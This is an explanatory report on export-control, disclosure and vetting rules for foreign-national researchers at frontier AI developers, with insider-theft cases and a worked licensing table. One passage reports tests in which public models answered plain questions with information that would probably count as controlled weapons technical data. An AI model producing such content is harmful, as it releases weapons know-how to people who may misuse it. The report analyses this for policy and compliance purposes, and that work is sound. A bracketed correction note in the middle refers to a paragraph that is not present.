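# Research-security rules for foreign-national staff at frontier AI developers, and how well they work

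## The rules, the people they cover and how leakage is counted

Research security is the set of laws, contract terms and workplace checks that governments and employers use to prevent technical knowledge from being taken or shared without its owner's permission. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Research security affects a large part of their staff, because most leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad or studied abroad, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security.

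What a foreign researcher may see at a frontier AI developer depends on immigration status as well as citizenship. US export law treats a Chinese citizen on a work visa as a foreign person, and the company may need a government licence before it shows her certain technology. The company may need no licence to show an Indian colleague the same material, because the requirement depends on the country. A Saudi colleague with a green card is not a foreign person under export law, which lets him see whatever an American may see. None of them has to give a federal funding agency a list of foreign posts and payments unless they also take part in federally funded research, but the company can require such a list by contract. It then learns who has a second employer or a relative whom a foreign government could threaten, and it gains a ground for dismissal if the answers turn out to be false, though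 it gains little protection against a careful liar.

### Four bodies of rules

Export controls are meant to keep technology with military or strategic uses from countries that might use it against the United States. The two main sets of rules are the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. Both bind the employer, as the holder of the technology. Both also apply inside the office, because they treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security exempts lawful permanent residents and protected refugees and asylees, according to its *Guidelines for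 Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). For everyone else, the EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR count every citizenship the person holds or has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, so a former Chinese citizen who is now Canadian counts as Canadian under the EAR but as both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR. Companies usually set out how they will comply in a technology control plan, which specifies who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. Commerce can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which notifies it that it needs a licence for specified exports. Anthropic received one in June 2026 that covered its own foreign employees' access to two models.

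Disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules target hidden loyalties. The typical worry is a scientist who takes American public money while a foreign university also pays her or has a claim on her time and results. Officials most want to know about talent programmes, the state-backed schemes (especially Chinese ones) that pay researchers abroad to bring work or expertise home. In January 2021 the White House, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, told funding agencies to require disclosure from people who "significantly influence the design, conduct, reporting, reviewing, or funding" of federally funded research. This covers a professor of any nationality who runs a federal grant, but not an engineer whose work a private company pays for. The engineer's duty to disclose comes from her employment contract, and a false answer will usually get her fired, whereas a false answer on a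 grant form can be a federal crime.

Personnel vetting is meant to reduce insider risk, the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages. No general federal law obliges a private AI developer to vet researchers who do unclassified work, so each company sets its own rules and decides whom they cover. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, expect security practice to stay uneven across the industry as long as it rests on self-regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic says it runs strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In the filing before its stock-market listing, the company warns of applicants with false identities and of state-backed actors who could put pressure on staff after they join. A background check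 at hiring may catch a false identity, but it can't detect a later threat, such as one against an employee's parents.

Trade-secret and espionage law punishes the theft itself, and it applies to everybody, including US citizens. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2016) describes two main offences. Theft of trade secrets (section 1832 of the federal criminal code) requires the thief to know that the owner will lose and someone else will gain. Economic espionage (section 1831) requires an intention to benefit a foreign government or one of its instruments or agents. The law also gives companies another reason to ask questions and restrict access. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2011), information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so the law may not protect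 files that a company never guarded.

Of these four, only export control makes a person's nationality the legal test. The other three can still affect foreign staff more in practice, depending on how people apply them, but evidence is needed to show whether they do.

### What there is to steal

The most valuable single object at a frontier developer is the set of files holding its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. In a letter to nine AI companies published in April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley compared stolen weights to a finished product rather than a blueprint (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*). The comparison is a good one. Someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to find the alloys, build the machine tools and work through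 the failed tests, whereas a thief with the weights can load them onto suitable computers and have the capability that the developer spent a fortune to reach, without repeating the training run. Copying also leaves the original files in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

A stolen model is of limited use without enough advanced chips to run it, and it loses its lead once developers release better models, which now happens every few months. But Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its safeguards fell short against sophisticated insiders, and added that no leading developer had reached the level required, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

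Training methods keep their value longer than any one model because a rival can use them on its next model as well as its current one. They include code, recipes for preparing data and knowledge of which experiments failed. Researchers can remember much of this, so download logs won't show everything they take with them. Chip and data-centre designs are also valuable. The Department of Justice alleged in 2024 that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had stolen over 500 confidential files of AI trade secrets about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains and runs its models. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, argues in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a spy can also learn a good deal just from what a company is working on and who its partners are.

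Technology leakage, meaning protected technical information leaving its owner without permission, can happen without a foreign government's involvement. AI staff often move between American companies, and some of these moves lead to lawsuits. *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal story in Mint, mentions xAI's suit against an engineer who went to OpenAI, and litigation between OpenAI and Apple over files that poached employees allegedly took. Rules that cover only foreign nationals would miss many such cases.

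### University evidence and company evidence

Most of the systematic data on research security come from universities and federally funded research, because a grant application is a dated, signed record of what a scientist told the government about foreign posts and money. Agency staff can compare the application with the scientist's publications, investigators can open a file, prosecutors can charge a false statement, and outside scholars can count the results. The China Initiative, the Justice Department's programme of 2018 to 2022 against Chinese economic espionage, added many academic prosecutions to these data. A good number were research-integrity cases, which rest on a failure to disclose foreign posts, funding or affiliations.

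Private companies leave no comparable record, because a developer can dismiss an engineer, settle a lawsuit or say nothing. Just Security points out that company-level figures on foreign staff are not public, and the two senators evidently didn't have them. In their letter, they asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of those can access model weights, which roles are closed to them, and whether it has any policy of telling the government about a suspected theft.

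We can infer little about theft at companies from what happens at universities, because university scientists work towards publication and people outside their labs can learn most of what they do.

[Correction: the paragraph just above, beginning "How far can one reason", came out garbled and should be deleted. The text below replaces it.]

University cases are a limited guide to what happens at companies. University scientists mostly work towards publication, so there is often little to steal, and a case may involve nothing more than an undeclared second appointment. A frontier developer keeps its best work secret, so a person with the same undeclared tie could do far more damage there. The university record therefore probably understates the share of company cases in which technology is at stake. It is also of little use for estimating how often company staff break disclosure rules, because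 engineers without federal grants have no grant forms to fill in. Thefts are also detected and reported differently. Companies can log access and film corridors in a way that few university departments do, but they also have commercial reasons to keep a theft quiet.

Security consultants fill some of the gap with estimates. "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, told the Wall Street Journal. He may be right, but the story gives no count to support him. Evidence about deterrence probably transfers better between universities and AI developers, because a Chinese doctoral student choosing between them faces the same visa system and reads the same news.

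### Four levels of leakage

Totals of "espionage cases" lump together very different acts. A four-level scale sorts them by what happened to the technology:

- (a) No technology at issue. The case rests on paperwork, such as an undeclared post, a visa form or a tax return.
- (b) Attempted or improper access. Someone tried to reach material without permission, or did reach it, but nothing shows that it left.
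- (c) Information taken out of the organisation, for instance to a private laptop, a personal cloud account or a new employer.
- (d) Information delivered to a foreign company or government.

Headlines can easily blur (c) and (d). An engineer who downloads files to impress her next employer has reached (c), but she may never reach (d) if that employer is in California.

The statute that prosecutors choose is a poor guide to a case's level and can make it look too low or too high, as two invented cases show. In the first, an engineer copies a folder of training code to a private drive a week before she leaves for a job abroad. Her company doesn't want to discuss the code in open court, so prosecutors charge her only with lying to the FBI about the drive. This is an ancillary offence, a charge that does not itself allege taking technology, so a dataset sorted by statute would put her case at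 (a), although the facts put it at (c). In the second, a researcher promises his employer's chip design to a foreign ministry and tries a colleague's password, but the system locks him out and he gets no further. A jury convicts him of attempted economic espionage, which is possible because the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1831. Economic espionage* covers attempts as well as completed thefts. A dataset sorted by statute would put his case at (d), although the facts put it at (b).

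A real case has the same problem. In October 2026 the Department of Justice (2026), in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, announced a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company. The charge is for eavesdropping, but the complaint alleges that he hid a recorder in an executive conference room where staff often discussed proprietary research and product plans. Prosecutors have since alleged that he had contacts with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character" and stresses that he is not charged with trade-secret theft or with working as a foreign agent. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device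 in company offices* reported that OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the company. On the allegations so far, the case belongs at (b), and it would move to (c) if investigators showed that recordings had left the building. Alfozan is a lawful permanent resident, so the deemed-export rule did not apply to him.

### Three measures of success

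The number of secrets protected is the most obvious test of the rules but also the hardest to apply, because a theft that never happened leaves no record. Efforts to prevent theft are easier to count. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Those figures show that the company is worried, and perhaps that it is growing, but not how many leaks the new staff stopped.

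A separate measure is the burden on people who took nothing but still lost a job, spent years under investigation or sat idle while a licence application was processed. It should be reported with the number of people checked, because a check that catches one thief may be justified if it covers fifty people but not if it covers fifty thousand.

Talent lost covers researchers who leave or never come. Part of it is the chilling effect, meaning lawful work, collaboration or migration that people give up for fear of suspicion or punishment. In its filing, Anthropic warns that immigration limits could hurt its recruiting, and the company had 219 approvals for H-1B skilled-worker visas between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. The warning is a legal precaution and not evidence of actual losses,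 but the mechanism is plausible. Losing talent also complicates the first measure, since a researcher whom the rules drive to a foreign competitor takes what she remembers with her.

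## Export rules for foreign employees of AI developers

Export law does not stop an AI developer from hiring foreign researchers. According to the *Deemed Export FAQs* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company may even hire someone who spent three years at an organisation on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements. The deemed-export rule applies later, when the company is about to show or tell the new employee something controlled. BIS regulates these disclosures because it thinks no way of passing on sensitive know-how is more effective than working side by side.

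### The deemed-export rule step by step

The employer first checks the employee's immigration status and can end the review if the employee is not a foreign person. Students, visiting scholars and staff on work visas are all foreign persons. Researchers are also foreign persons while their green-card applications are pending, which can take many years for Indian and Chinese applicants.

The employer then has to classify what the employee would see or hear. The rule covers source code (the form of a program that people write and read) and "technology" (information necessary to develop, produce or use an item). It does not cover object code (the form that a computer runs), according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. An engineer may therefore be allowed to run a compiled program without being allowed to read its source code. A conversation at a whiteboard or a look at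 a colleague's screen counts as a release of technology if it reveals controlled information. If the company knows that an employee will use a password to open controlled files, giving her the password requires the same permission as giving her the files.

Much AI research falls outside the EAR because it is public. Information is exempt once anyone can get it, whether from a journal, an open conference or a website, and is free to pass it on. A manuscript under review is exempt if the researchers intend to publish it. The EAR also exempt fundamental research, which is work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions.

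Universities can rely on that exemption for much of their work, but a frontier developer can't use it for its secrets, because a result comes under the EAR once a company decides to keep it proprietary. Suppose a doctoral student and an engineer at a developer find the same training trick. The student, who plans to publish, can explain it to anybody, but the engineer's employer has to check the rules before she explains it to a colleague on a work visa.

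Developers can often share technology with a foreign colleague without a licence, because most items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't need one. The Commerce Control List sets out the items that may. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and gives reasons for control, which determine which countries a licence is required for. Anything under the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and can usually be shared with a foreign colleague without a licence. The main exceptions concern dangerous uses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes "catch-all" rules from the early 1990s that require a licence even for unlisted items when they are meant for missiles or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

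For listed technology, the employee's country matters, and BIS goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residence. It treats an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain as British, even after he moves to the United States, as long as he keeps his British status. If the facts are unclear, for instance because someone may be involved in a missile programme, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. A current job abroad can also affect whether a licence is needed. In one of BIS's examples, an Indian is on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List. The American firm hosting him needs a licence to discuss technology with him even if it is not controlled for India, because BIS treats a disclosure to him as a disclosure to his employer. The same reasoning would cover an AI researcher still employed by a Chinese university on the Entity List.

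According to Just Security, licence exceptions allow some releases to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, the largest group of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. The company has to apply for a licence for releases to them.

The employer files a separate application for each person. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) call for the person's passport, visa and work permit, and a letter explaining what she will do, at which address, with which technology, and what the company hopes to gain from her work. "For research purposes" is not a sufficient description. Her résumé has to give her place of birth, every citizenship and permanent residency, her degrees, jobs and publications, and any military service, including compulsory service. She must explain any gaps. The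 company should also list her ties to the United States, such as family or property, and attach its technology control plan.

BIS's stated policy is to approve a licence application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion to unauthorised uses or users and the company accepts the licence conditions. So the employee's nationality determines whether the company needs a licence, and their history and job help determine whether BIS grants it. But BIS also applies the licensing policy for the technology involved, which can be much stricter.

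The guidelines refer to established time limits for review without giving a waiting time in days, and they warn that missing information causes delay. While the application is pending, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work, but she can do any other work. This may be a small inconvenience for a large team but a serious one for a researcher hired specifically for that project.

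If BIS approves, the employee certifies in writing that she understands the conditions. The company reports every year on whether her job or immigration status has changed, and the licence lasts only as long as her visa and work permit do. If she leaves, the company must tell BIS and, if it knows, say where she has gone. These requirements end if she gets a green card.

### The export question on the visa petition

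Employers have to consider export rules before many foreign researchers start work. To sponsor one, a company files Form I-129 with US Citizenship and Immigration Services. In Part 6 of the form, it certifies that it has reviewed the export rules and either needs no licence to share controlled technology with the researcher or will withhold that technology until it has one. The agency added Part 6 in a November 2010 revision, and it applies to petitions for H-1B, H-1B1, L-1 and O-1A visas, according to *Revised Form I-129 Form Requires Petitioners Certify Compliance with Export Controls* (2011), by BIS and the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), the State Department office that administers the ITAR.

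Carnegie Mellon University's *H-1B Visa Reviews* says Part 6 appears in the 2010 form and later editions. The edition dated 27 February 2026 has been compulsory since 1 April. National Law Review (2026) highlights that employers using this edition must now give detailed job requirements.

The certification is a forecast and can go out of date. A researcher hired to improve speech recognition may join a chip-design team a year later, and the company then has to check again. The certification also does not cover people outside those four visa categories. A graduate who joins a developer on the work permission that comes with a student visa has no Part 6 certification, although the deemed-export rule also applies to her.

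### How the ITAR treat nationality

The ITAR are much stricter. They count current permanent residency as well as past and present citizenships, according to the text on CustomsMobile. They also name countries for which the State Department's policy is to refuse licences, and FindLaw lists these as Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. A company that applies for a licence for a Chinese researcher therefore has some hope of getting one under the EAR but should expect a refusal under the ITAR.

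One part of the ITAR takes a different approach, which some lawyers would like AI companies to copy. Section 126.18 (eCFR, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*) lets a foreign company that already has permission to hold unclassified American defence data share it with employees of other nationalities, if the company guards against diversion. It can do this by hiring people with a security clearance from the host government, or by having employees sign a non-disclosure agreement and screening them for "substantive contacts" with the prohibited countries. These include regular travel there, a home or a salary there, business relationships, and recent or continuing contact with those countries' nationals, but nationality does not by itself bar anyone.

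Just Security offers this exemption as a model for personnel screening at AI developers, but it covers foreign companies, governments and international organisations, not an American developer's own staff in the United States.

The EAR contain a similar provision for organisations abroad, with odd results. Suppose a developer's London office may lawfully hold a controlled chip design. If the office has the right procedures and its screening raises no concern, it can show the design to a Chinese citizen on its permanent staff without a licence for her. If she transfers to San Francisco and the design requires a licence for China, the company has to apply for one before showing her the same design.

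A test of contacts can also end up sorting employees largely by nationality. Section 126.18 presumes a risk of diversion once a company finds that an employee has substantive contacts with a country on the denial list, unless the State Department decides otherwise. A Chinese engineer who phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and the definition of substantive contacts, read literally, would cover almost every Chinese employee with living relatives in China. Whether the test works better than a nationality rule therefore depends on how companies and officials interpret that definition.

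### What is controlled in AI work

A company needs a licence to release technology on the Commerce Control List to a foreign person if the list requires one for that person's country, but it needs none to release published results. At an AI developer, the clearest candidates for a licence are technologies other than its models. Some semiconductor technology is on the list, for example, so a developer that designs its own chips has good reason to check how each design is classified. A developer with military contracts may also have ITAR problems, because training data that reflects the performance or targeting parameters of ITAR-listed weapons systems may count as technical data, according to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*.

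Model weights were on the Commerce Control List for 22 months, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the entry. Export controls on AI began in October 2022 with tighter limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the controls to weights under a new code, ECCN 4E091. The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies needed a licence to send these weights to any country, although an exception covered many transfers to allies. The entry excluded published weights and any closed model trained with less computing than the most powerful open model. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the threshold, according to Mondaq (2025).

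This control would probably have had little effect on foreign staff in the United States even if BIS had enforced it. Mondaq reports that the control required no licence for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in a favoured group of countries, and Perkins Coie, a law firm, also describes an exemption for deemed exports. On these accounts, the drafters wanted to stop weights from crossing borders and did not try to keep a developer's own foreign engineers from accessing the weights.

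The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in an interim final rule released in November 2026, according to National Law Review. The same rule introduced a control on remote access to advanced chips, but it is aimed at companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other places, not at Chinese citizens who use their American employer's computers.

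No export-control entry for model weights remains, but *Sovereign by necessity* points out that the retreat from the Diffusion Rule left the legal authority intact. BIS can write a new entry or send an is-informed letter to one company, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

### Disputes over running a model and reading its answers

In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An employee who prompts a model on the company's servers receives text, not the weights or source code, so on this view a developer may let foreign staff run a model without a licence.

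BIS has since departed from that approach twice without a change in the statute. The letter to Anthropic treated access to a model as a release, and the November rule restricts some remote use of chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill. The three opinions were still on BIS's website in June, so a company can cite them, but it would be unwise to assume BIS will always follow them. The underlying difficulty, according to Tech Policy Press, is that the rules were built for separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a model is continuously available.

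Lawyers also disagree about whether a model can be "technology". The EAR define technology by reference to another item that it helps people develop, produce or use, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letter identified no such item. The definition does include the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before today's language models.

Reading a model's answer might be an export even if running the model is not. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that both sets of rules control information because of its content, whether a person or a machine produced it. If a model gives a foreign employee a working method for making a controlled component, the company has released controlled technology to her. The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert who used to classify items for DDTC.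 The institute put plain questions to publicly available models from four leading American developers, without trying to trick the models. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of weapons or military equipment.

The tests show that the problem exists, but not how common or serious it is. Nobody checked the answers by building anything from them. The institute has sensibly kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the rules, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the classifications.

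The obvious objection is that models learn mostly from public text, and published information is exempt. The article gives three replies. First, a model can combine scattered facts into something that no single source contains. Second, some information that counts as published under the EAR may not meet the narrower ITAR test for the public domain. Third, an answer to one user is not a publication. The third reply adds little on its own, because a fact on a public website remains published when a chatbot repeats it in private. The first is the most important, but neither BIS nor DDTC has given authoritative guidance on whether a model creates new technology when it assembles 50 public facts into a procedure that nobody has written down.

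Developers have particular reason to care about these rules in their own offices, because internal models may be more capable than the public versions, may lack their safeguards, and contain extensive biological knowledge. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often exceeded human experts in biological knowledge.

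### Technology control plans at an AI company

Companies use technology control plans to manage releases of controlled technology to foreign employees. BIS asks for a plan with each licence application and looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A company can also adopt a plan without applying for a licence. Just Security argues that every frontier developer should have one if its foreign staff might access controlled information.

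Some of these elements carry over easily from a chip factory or an aerospace firm. Senior managers have to back the plan when it delays a project. The company may need rooms where a team doing sensitive work can talk and use a whiteboard without other staff hearing or seeing. Training has to explain that a chat over lunch can be an export, which few engineers would guess. Self-evaluation means checking now and then that people follow the plan, including those whom colleagues are reluctant to challenge.

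Information security needs the most adaptation. An aerospace firm can record who opened which drawing, but an AI model can produce a drawing that did not exist until an employee asked for it. Just Security therefore recommends that developers log the prompts and outputs of internal models. Logs may deter misuse, and they help a company detect violations and report them voluntarily. They can't undo a release, because the employee has already read the output by the time anyone reviews the log.

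Reviewing the logs is also hard, because an expert can take hours to decide whether one technical answer is controlled, and a large developer's staff will write far more prompts than experts can read. But identifying users is easier inside the company than on a public website, where they can lie about who and where they are. An employer has its employees' immigration papers on file and can link each prompt to a person whose status it knows.

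A Just Security article proposes screening staff more closely the more access they have. Most would need only an immigration status check and a check against government lists. People who query unreleased models would face a review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny. ITAR policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals, so according to the article, companies may have to exclude some employees entirely from work designed to draw weapons-related information out of a model, such as certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations. The article does not recommend excluding them from models in general.

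### Four employees and three requests

The table shows how the export rules would likely apply if four employees of an American developer each asked to run an unreleased model, read the code that trains it and join an evaluation of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A Canadian, an Indian and a Chinese citizen are on work visas, and a second Chinese citizen has a green card. In this example, no is-informed letter is in force, and the training code is secret but contains nothing on the Commerce Control List.

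| Employee | Run the model | Read the training code | Join the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer, work visa | Probably no licence | Probably no licence | Commerce licence unlikely; State Department authorisation if answers contain ITAR data |
| Indian researcher, work visa | Probably no licence | Probably no licence | Possible Commerce licence; State Department authorisation if answers contain ITAR data |
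| Chinese citizen, green card | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Chinese citizen, work visa | Probably no licence | Probably no licence | Possible Commerce licence; State Department refusal if answers contain ITAR data |

Neither the EAR nor the ITAR treats the green-card holder as a foreign person, so his case is settled. Like his colleague on a visa, he may have relatives in China whom the government there might be able to threaten. Export law doesn't cover that risk, so any extra check on him has to come from the company's own vetting.

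Export law does little to protect a developer's training code, which contains some of its most valuable knowledge. Showing source code to any of the three visa holders is clearly a deemed export, but unlisted code usually needs no licence, so all three can probably read the company's training code without one. That would change for the Chinese visa holder if she were still employed by a university on the Entity List. The company can still restrict access to the code for commercial reasons, including for American employees.

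The answers about running the model are less certain. They rest on the three old opinions and on the assumptions that the model is not itself controlled technology and that its use is ordinary, such as asking it to fix a bug. If one of the visa holders asked it how to make a listed component, the company might have to classify the model's answer, and then her country would matter.

The evaluation carries that risk because the team deliberately asks for dangerous information, often from a version of the model without its usual safeguards. A textbook answer would be exempt as published, but a new and detailed procedure might be controlled under the EAR or the ITAR. The catch-all rule on biological weapons is less likely to apply, because the company is testing the model and not supplying a weapons programme, unless it learns that a team member plans to use the information for a weapon. The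 company can't know in advance which answers it will get, and it would need any licence before the foreign employees saw a controlled answer. It would be prudent to keep the Chinese visa holder out of the evaluation and to take legal advice before admitting the Indian and Canadian employees.

If the Canadian had once been a Chinese citizen, his first two requests would get the same answers, but his request for ITAR data would fall under the policy of denial, like the Chinese visa holder's. A company that records only current citizenship would miss this.

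The simplest policy would be to keep every foreign national out of the evaluation, but this could raise problems under discrimination law and would make the testing worse if it excluded some of the company's best biologists. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that, across the field, rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may similarly be adding to the risk.

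## Disclosure, conflict-of-interest checks and vetting

Export rules don't cover an American engineer whom a foreign company secretly pays. The federal government addresses such hidden ties mainly by requiring scientists to disclose them, under rules designed for research grants.

### Federal disclosure rules and whom they bind

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, the 2021 directive on federally funded research, requires researchers who lead projects to list their jobs and appointments, paid or unpaid, all other support for their work, and any participation in a foreign government's programme. The Biden administration's January 2022 implementation guidance asked agencies to standardise their forms, and they have since been moving to two common ones.

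On the first form, a biographical sketch, a computer scientist applying to the National Science Foundation would have to list an unpaid honorary post in Shanghai. The second covers current and pending support, such as a grant from a Chinese university or a visiting student whose salary someone else pays. She certifies that both are accurate, and knowingly lying can bring up to five years in prison. Congress had put a similar duty into section 223 of the 2021 defence authorisation act two weeks before the memorandum. Under that section, an agency can respond to a violation by rejecting the application, ending the award or barring the researcher from funding.

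The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 goes beyond disclosure by barring members of a "malign foreign talent recruitment programme" from federally funded projects. To meet the definition, a programme must involve a foreign sponsor offering money, research funding, a title or some other benefit in return for conduct such as handing over intellectual property without permission, recruiting colleagues, hiding the arrangement or accepting a contract that is nearly impossible to leave. The sponsor must also have a link to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or the programme or institution must be on a Pentagon list. A visiting professorship in Beijing would probably be allowed if the researcher had declared it and could give it up at any time, but it would be barred if the contract forbade her to mention it.

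When they apply for funding and every year after that, researchers certify that they are not in such a programme. Their employers certify that they have told the researchers about the rule. The rule applies regardless of nationality, so a Chinese citizen who is not in such a programme is eligible.

The 2021 act reaches private AI developers only through research and development awards, which can be grants, contracts or similar agreements. It excludes purchases for an agency's administrative needs, so selling chatbot subscriptions to a federal office doesn't bring a developer's staff under the rules. If a developer took an agency's money to do research, the people doing the substantive work could be covered once the agency designated them. Engineers training the company's best model with its own money would still have nothing to declare to the government.

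Some staff come under the rules because they also hold university posts. A part-time professor who applies for a federal grant has to declare his job at the developer and any post abroad. But he sends the form to the agency through his university, and the developer may never see it.

The federal rules therefore apply to developers only in limited cases. The Justice Department says that Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, had applied to a Chinese talent programme. It also alleged in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024) that he was secretly working for two technology companies based in China. As a commercial engineer, he had no grant form on which to declare the application or the alleged work.

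### What developers ask and check

Company policies add detail to the employment contract's duty to disclose. Google's published code of conduct, for example, treats outside jobs, advisory roles, board seats and an employee's own start-up as possible conflicts of interest. Such policies can be broader than the federal rules because they cover every employee and ties to any competitor, including American ones.

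Disclosure rules depend on honest answers. A company can check answers against corporate registries, patent filings and conference programmes, which may show a second job that an employee left out. It is much less likely to find a private payment or a promise of a job.

Background checks normally cover identity, education, past employment and criminal records. Press reports suggest that some developers have gone further. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* summarises a Financial Times story from June 2024, in which people working with the companies described tighter screening of staff and applicants at Google and OpenAI. The venture capital firm Sequoia had encouraged some of the companies it invests in to do the same. The article gives no details of the extra checks, how many people they covered or whether anyone failed them. It also reports worries that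 the campaign would feed xenophobia in an industry with many workers of Asian ancestry.

The companies' own documents cover controls on access in more detail than checks on people. OpenAI's 2024 post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes giving employees only the access their work needs and requiring more than one person to approve access to stored research weights. In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter security level for more dangerous models, it described two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems. Weights are very large files, so if the limit is low enough, a thief needs a long time to copy them and the security team has a better chance of noticing.

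These controls have an advantage over nationality rules because they apply equally to an American employee with gambling debts and a Chinese employee with parents in Shanghai, and they still work if the background check was wrong. They protect weights better than they protect researchers' know-how.

Access controls also don't determine who can be trusted to approve requests. For the most sensitive jobs, an article in Just Security suggests that developers adapt SEAD-4, the federal guidelines for deciding on security clearances. Officials consider factors such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial problems, and they can take mitigating facts into account, such as deep roots in the United States. The article suggests adding a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting after hiring, and notes that a draft industry standard from the Security Level 5 Task Force proposes graduated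 vetting too.

Comparing company vetting with security clearances is useful but makes the companies look slightly better than they should. Government investigators can consult intelligence files and interview neighbours, while a developer relies on a questionnaire, a commercial screening firm and whatever its security staff can find. Someone who loses a clearance can usually appeal, but a developer may not owe a rejected employee an explanation.

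Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, was charged in October 2026 with bugging a conference room. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family was urging him over WhatsApp to come home and work on an AI initiative, according to Mint's *Links to Saudi royal family, plans to leave US*. A questionnaire about foreign contacts would have covered this, but would have revealed it only if he answered truthfully.

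Monitoring uncovered the device. The Department of Justice says it was installed around 28 September and found on 30 September. Security cameras had allegedly recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there. OpenAI said it used its own AI to identify the culprit and that its security programme is designed to cover insider risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). On 5 October, company staff found a second, similar recorder in a bag he had left unattended, according to prosecutors in IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder* (2026). If the allegations are right, the checks failed to prevent the bugging but ended it within days.

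Training helps mainly with staff who mean no harm. For example, an engineer whose old supervisor in Beijing offers to pay her for giving a lecture needs to know whom to ask before she accepts. She is more likely to ask if she expects advice rather than an investigation.

### Where an access restriction becomes discrimination

Two federal statutes set most of the limits on treating staff differently by citizenship or national origin. Section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code bars employers with four or more workers from refusing to hire someone, or firing them, because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, asylees and most permanent residents, but not people on work visas. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The section also bans national-origin discrimination, but only at employers too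 small to be covered by the second statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

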